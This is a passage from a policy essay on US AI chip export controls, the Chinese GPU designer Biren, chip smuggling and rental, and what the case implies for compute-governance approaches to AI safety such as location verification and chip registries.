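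This makes a strong case that the controls limit how much compute China can produce for itself. Whether they limit Chinese models depends on how much compute Chinese labs can get elsewhere, which is the main subject of the CSIS report. CSIS attributes DeepSeek's success partly to flaws in the 2022 rule, which let Nvidia turn A100s into legal A800s by blowing fuses on finished chips to slow their connections. Former officials told CSIS that the administration understood the problem by December 2022, but it didn't change the thresholds until October 2023. CSIS still supports controls as part of an American strategy for winning the AI race. It argues that this strategy can succeed only if the United States prevents large-scale smuggling and keeps Huawei and SMIC from building a viable alternative to Nvidia and TSMC. It expects both to be very hard, because controls can "at best slow and disrupt"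 Chinese efforts on either front.

### Did the controls help Biren?

The timing of Biren's growth fits the backfire argument well. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of even the reduced Nvidia chips, and Biren's revenue rose sharply in the second half of that year. *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Associated Press his company had held about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. IDC put Nvidia's share at 55% in 2025 and 34% in the first half of 2026.

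Beijing also restricted Chinese companies' access to American chips. After Washington allowed the H20 again in July 2025, Beijing told Chinese companies to stop ordering Nvidia's chips. Washington cleared the more powerful H200 that December, but Beijing took several more months to permit purchases, and then only for certain institutions and uses. McGuire thought Beijing's refusal of American chips was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. That looks less likely now, because *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* (劉, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Chinese companies still needed approval to import the Nvidia chips that US rules allow.

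China was going to build up a domestic chip industry even without the AI chip controls. ITIF's own figures include national semiconductor funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion yuan in 2019, years before the first of those controls. The controls may have pushed Beijing to move faster by showing how easily Washington could cut off supply, and they probably made Chinese customers more willing to accept inferior domestic chips. But no one knows how much faster China moved as a result.

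Nvidia also remains in the Chinese market. In December 2025, Bernstein predicted that its share would drop to 8% in 2026, according to TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025). IDC put the share at 34% for the first half, more than four times Bernstein's prediction, and Nvidia still shipped more chips than Huawei.

The controls could have either raised or lowered Biren's revenue on balance. Without them, Biren would have had access to TSMC's factories and a chip that beat Nvidia's A100 on paper, but it would have had to sell that chip against Nvidia's full range, to customers whose software ran on Nvidia hardware. The controls left it with a worse foundry but a market short of chips.

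ITIF proposes letting Nvidia sell more freely in China while the United States and its allies keep restricting chipmaking equipment. If the foundry restrictions also stayed in place, Biren would have to compete with Nvidia without TSMC making its chips, which is surely the worst case for Biren. The backfire argument is therefore a reason not to ban chip sales, but it gives no reason to let TSMC make Biren's chips.

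Higher revenue for Biren also doesn't mean more compute for China. A customer who buys a slower Biren card instead of an H200 gets less computing power, even though Biren's sales go up. The harm that ITIF fears would come later, if Biren uses the money to design better chips. Biren spent 41% more on research in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but SMIC and Hua Hong still have to be able to make the chips it designs.

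### What Chinese labs train on

No frontier lab appears to have announced a large training run on Biren's chips. Blackwood reports that Biren has installed clusters of about a thousand cards for telecom operators, state computing platforms and commercial data centres, and that its software supports models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and others. This support lets customers run finished models on Biren hardware, but it is not evidence that the developers trained them there.

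A thousand cards is also a small number by frontier standards. According to CSIS, DeepSeek used 2.788 million hours of processor time on Nvidia H800s to train V3, its December 2024 model. A thousand Biren cards would need 116 days to do the same training even if each matched an H800, a generous assumption given the age of Biren's current products. Patel and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4, a model from early 2023, took about 24,000 A100s.

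In the known cases, Chinese developers have rarely trained models on Chinese chips of any make. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper from the think tank CNAS, cites data on 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two of which were trained on Chinese chips. More have followed, including the image generator GLM-Image from the Chinese lab Zhipu. ComSoc's *China’s open source AI models to capture a larger share* (2026) says GLM-Image was trained on domestic chips but doesn't name their maker. But in July 2026, Li (2026) reported in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Nvidia still dominated the largest training runs, even as Chinese makers passed half of the domestic market.

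Many of these Nvidia chips entered China legally, but some were smuggled. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips provided a tenth of the training compute that China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%. They extrapolated from press reports and online listings, so the numbers are rough. The only other sources of Chinese compute they count are Huawei's chips and Nvidia's H20. They leave out Biren, whose 2024 sales were too small to change the total much.

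Newer figures are no clearer about where the chips come from. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC did not break down Nvidia's 34% share by product or say whether it includes the B200 and B300, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China.

### Kimi K3 and rented chips

A Chinese lab can also use Nvidia chips without importing them. Until November 2026 it could legally rent them in a data centre in a country such as Malaysia or Thailand and use them over the internet.

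In July 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining banned Nvidia hardware and of using the same kind of chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. The official had not coordinated the accusation with the Commerce Department, whose enforcement staff began to review offshore access only a few days later. The smuggling charge is unproven, and the remote use, if it happened, was probably lawful.

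K3 is the most recent indication of the gap between American and Chinese models, but it is a crude one because "nearly as high" can't be converted into months. CSIS had judged DeepSeek's models from the winter of 2024–25 broadly comparable to the best American models of mid-2024, a lag of about half a year. If both judgements are right, the gap in models did not widen over the next year and a half, although McGuire expected the gap in chips to grow throughout that time. Access to Nvidia chips through old stock, smuggling and rental would partly explain why the gap in models did not widen, and more efficient training methods may explain much of the rest.

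The controls may still have slowed Chinese labs, because without them K3 might have come out earlier or beaten its American rivals. The best evidence comes from DeepSeek. McGuire reports that it has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint, most recently in the December 2025 paper on its V3.2 model. A lab has some reason to exaggerate its constraints, but DeepSeek also designed its models around the slower connections between H800 chips, which is a lot of work to do just to support an exaggeration.

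BIS restricted rental in the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. In August, Stanciuc had reported doubts about whether the agency could police cloud services, since its powers concern the movement of goods. The new rule avoids this problem by regulating the chips. According to Morrison Foerster, a supplier now needs a licence to export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide computing power of more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold equals about 758 of them. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a provider cannot avoid the threshold by listing a large cluster as several small sites.

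The threshold is low for a frontier lab but not negligible. At full use, 758 H100s could repeat the V3 training run in about five months. Data centres that were already providing more than the threshold to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

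## What does the case imply for AI safety strategies that rely on controlling compute?

Export controls are one form of compute governance, which means using control over computing power, or information about it, to influence AI development. The US government introduced its chip controls mainly to stay ahead of China. Many AI safety researchers instead want governments to be able to notice a dangerous AI project and slow or stop it, and they think chips are the easiest place to intervene.

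*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) sets out the standard case for controlling compute, which is that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that its supply chain is concentrated in a few companies. Data, algorithms and trained models are harder to control, because anyone who has a copy can make another.

Biren plays little part in this literature, and no prominent safety argument appears to rest on it. Sastry and colleagues illustrate Chinese progress in chipmaking with the 7-nanometre phone chip made for Huawei. Biren is still a useful check on the four properties, because it lost its foundry and then found another.

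### The four properties and Biren

Compute is detectable because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, which need a lot of electricity and cooling. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images, company disclosures and other evidence to study a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that is full of Chinese chips. It estimates that the site has 170 megawatts of computing equipment, equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s. The researchers dated the opening of some buildings partly by signs that their cooling-tower fans were turning. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the site has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

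Biren's known clusters, of about a thousand cards each, are much harder to spot. Sastry and colleagues put the power use of an eight-chip H100 system at 10.2 kilowatts. If Biren's cards use about as much, a thousand of them would need about 1.3 megawatts and would fit inside an ordinary data centre. Satellite images also can't show who designed the chips in a building.

A good is excludable if its owner can stop others from using it. TSMC's halt is strong evidence that chips are excludable, and it took effect before the chips were made, a step earlier than usual. But exclusion worked only on customers that TSMC could identify, as the dies that reached Huawei show, and it lasted only until Biren found a manufacturer in China.

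The Biren case is less encouraging about whether compute can be quantified. Removing a single link was enough to take the BR100 below the 2022 limit on data transfer, and the measure BIS adopted in 2023 relies on theoretical peak performance. So does the "H100-equivalent", a common unit in estimates of national computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines it as a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's. On its launch specifications, a BR100 counts as 1.03 H100s (2,048 ÷ 1,979). Governments can count chips fairly reliably, but the useful work those chips do also depends on their memory, connections and software.

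The last property, concentration, has changed the most since 2022. Sastry and colleagues report that in 2020 TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for chips at 10 nanometres and below. Biren now relies on Chinese manufacturers, and China is slowly replacing the foreign tools they use. CSET finds that Chinese toolmakers keep gaining market share, particularly in machines that deposit and etch material, but that lithography, the printing of circuits, remains one of their weakest areas.

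China's AI chip supply chain is still small. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which implies a roughly hundredfold gap in output. But China's supply chain is also highly concentrated, since only SMIC and Hua Hong can offer advanced capacity. The Chinese government could therefore use these two foundries to govern Chinese compute, while the United States has lost some of its ability to govern it from outside.

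### Export controls as a safety measure

One safety argument for export controls is that they create a lead which the leader can spend on caution. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, made this argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a buffer, which they could use to build powerful AI more carefully. (Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, so it also has a commercial interest in the controls.)

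The American lead over China is probably small, since CSIS's comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones implied a gap of about half a year in early 2025. If one American lab paused for three months, its American competitors could overtake it before a Chinese lab did, so the lead helps safety only if American labs slow down together, through regulation or an agreement. The lead could also disappear quickly if export policy changed. McGuire estimated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028.

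Another argument is that fewer competitors at the frontier would make it easier to agree on limits. Sastry and colleagues note this possibility and cite a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, *Racing to the Precipice*. In its mathematical model, teams race to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by neglecting safety. More teams can increase the danger, but so can more hostility between them. Export controls might reduce the number of teams while making the remaining ones more hostile, and the model doesn't show which effect would be larger in practice. Biren's case doesn't show this either, because Biren designs chips and cutting it off removed no AI lab from the race.

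Critics worry that the controls increase hostility between the United States and China. Alvin Graylin and Paul Triolo argued in *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race* (2025) that the two countries should cooperate on AI instead. On this view, the controls show Beijing that Washington intends to win, which gives Beijing a reason to hurry and to distrust any American proposal for joint limits. Supporters can reply that both countries had strong commercial and military reasons to race anyway, and that Washington could offer to relax the controls in a negotiation. But that offer becomes less valuable as China's own chips improve.

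The objection that Biren's history supports best is that the United States used its leverage too early. Sastry and colleagues attribute this worry to Paul Scharre of CNAS, who thought it would have been more prudent to keep China reliant on supply chains dominated by democracies. They also cite the reply from Gregory Allen of CSIS that China was working towards independence long before October 2022. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) extends the objection to newer rules, warning that each added layer of monitoring may shorten the period in which China still depends on American technology.

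Both sides are partly right. China would have tried to replace TSMC eventually, but Biren had little reason to move to a worse foundry until the controls forced it to. Washington can no longer threaten to cut Biren off from TSMC. But if Washington had waited, Chinese companies could have spent those years buying unrestricted Nvidia chips.

### Location checks and on-chip controls

Export controls act mainly at the point of sale, so some researchers want mechanisms built into the chips that keep working afterwards. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) argues that export controls alone must be very broad to be effective, which hurts American companies and may drive American technology out of foreign supply chains. On-chip mechanisms could allow narrower rules.

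Location verification is the closest to practical use. In the usual design, a trusted "landmark" server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives after *t* milliseconds must be within 100*t* kilometres of the server. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. Slow networks can make a chip look further away than it is, but never closer. To fake the location, a smuggler would have to extract the key or otherwise get a device near Singapore to answer for the chip.

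AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that Nvidia's chips already have the hardware for location verification, so a firmware update would be enough to add it. CSET concluded that such checks are more cost-effective than physical inspections, though ideally a small number of inspections would supplement them. Tang and Tran describe early versions as accurate only to within a few hundred miles, which is good enough to tell inspectors where to look but causes trouble near borders. They add that Nvidia has built software that shows which country a chip is in, though apparently only for its newer Blackwell-class chips.

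Other proposals would control what a chip can do. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses limits on how many chips an owner can connect, which would prevent large training runs but allow smaller jobs. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each future chip. Each block would check separately for a current authorisation, so an attacker would have no single point to disable.

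All of these depend on the chip's designer, who writes the firmware, installs the keys and decides which circuits go into the silicon. Biren has no evident reason to do any of this for Washington. While Biren still relied on TSMC, Washington could in principle have offered it a production licence in exchange for location checks. This would have been difficult in 2022, when the technology for such checks was less developed, and Biren might well have refused. Biren now manufactures in China, so Washington has little left to offer it.

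On-chip features could even win Biren customers. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, Chinese authorities summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. The proposed US Chip Security Act would require location checks. CAIS Action Fund, a safety group that supports the bill, stresses in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill's text rules out requiring a kill switch. That safeguard is sensible, but it may not reassure Chinese buyers who distrust Washington, and Biren sells an alternative.

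### Counting chips under an agreement

If the United States and China agreed to cap the computing power either could use to train AI, each would need to know roughly how many chips the other had. TSMC has production records for the chips it makes, and designers such as Nvidia have sales records, so the United States and its partners could estimate China's legal purchases of these chips without asking Beijing. Sastry and colleagues suggest putting this kind of information in an international chip registry.

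For Biren's chips, the equivalent records are in China. Sastry and colleagues doubt that anyone could secretly build a factory for advanced "ghost chips", but an existing factory might under-report its output. They suggest installing instruments on the production line or watching for undeclared purchases of materials. Installing instruments requires access to the factory, and purchases become harder to monitor from abroad as China buys more of its materials and tools at home.

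At the pace of early 2026, Chinese companies ship about 2.65 million domestic AI cards a year, so a 5% undercount would miss roughly 130,000. If each card did a third of the work of an Nvidia H800 and they all worked together perfectly, they could repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3 in under three days. At the power use of H100 systems, they would need about 170 megawatts, the same as Huawei's Horinger site, so they would be difficult to hide in one place. An owner could spread them over a hundred ordinary data centres, but training over slow long-distance connections would be much less efficient. Satellites and power records would therefore limit large-scale cheating, but a precise count would need Chinese consent.

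Consent is normal in arms control, and China would presumably ask for the same access to American data centres. Inspectors could also attach their own monitoring devices to chips or interview staff, which would require the host government's permission but not the chip designer's help. The United States is losing the ability to check on its own. That loss matters most before any agreement exists, when each side has to guess about the other. Sastry and colleagues compare this to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when mistaken estimates of Soviet missiles created pressure for an American build-up.

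### Does better software make chips matter less?

Strategies that rely on controlling compute could become less effective as developers need less of it each year to build the same model. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that training a model to the same capability takes about six times less compute each year. The price of running models is also falling, partly because hardware is getting cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by Epoch AI in September 2026, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a five- to tenfold annual fall.

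Efficiency gains help the leader as well as the follower. If a leader has ten times the follower's compute and both use the same methods, a sixfold improvement in efficiency leaves the ratio at ten to one, but it shortens the time the follower needs to match the leader's current model. If the follower has *k* times less compute and efficiency improves by a factor of *G* each year, that time is ln *k* / ln *G* years. The table applies this formula to a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and no new chips.

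| Yearly fall in training compute for the same capability | Source of the estimate | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Older models, 2012–2023 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | Epoch AI | 15 months |
| 16-fold | Low end for 2023–2025 | 10 months |
| 60-fold | High end for 2023–2025 | 7 months |

The 3-fold figure and the two higher ones come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the AI safety organisation MIRI. A reader on the forum LessWrong, where the paper also appeared, objected that the higher figures depend heavily on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used compute inefficiently. Such models make the next ones look like a huge improvement.

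The table also assumes that the follower learns every new method immediately. But leading labs keep many methods secret, and discovering new ones takes compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability, but that compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress. If this is right, a shortage of chips also slows the follower's search for better methods.

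How much safety a compute lead provides therefore depends on the danger. If the danger comes from having the most capable model in the world, the lead remains valuable, because the frontier keeps moving and reaching it still takes enormous amounts of compute. If it comes from a fixed level of capability, such as being able to help design a biological weapon, the follower will eventually reach that level and controls can only delay it. Sastry and colleagues suggest using the larger, more governable supply of compute to build defences in the meantime, for example in biosecurity and cybersecurity, though faster efficiency gains leave less time to do so.
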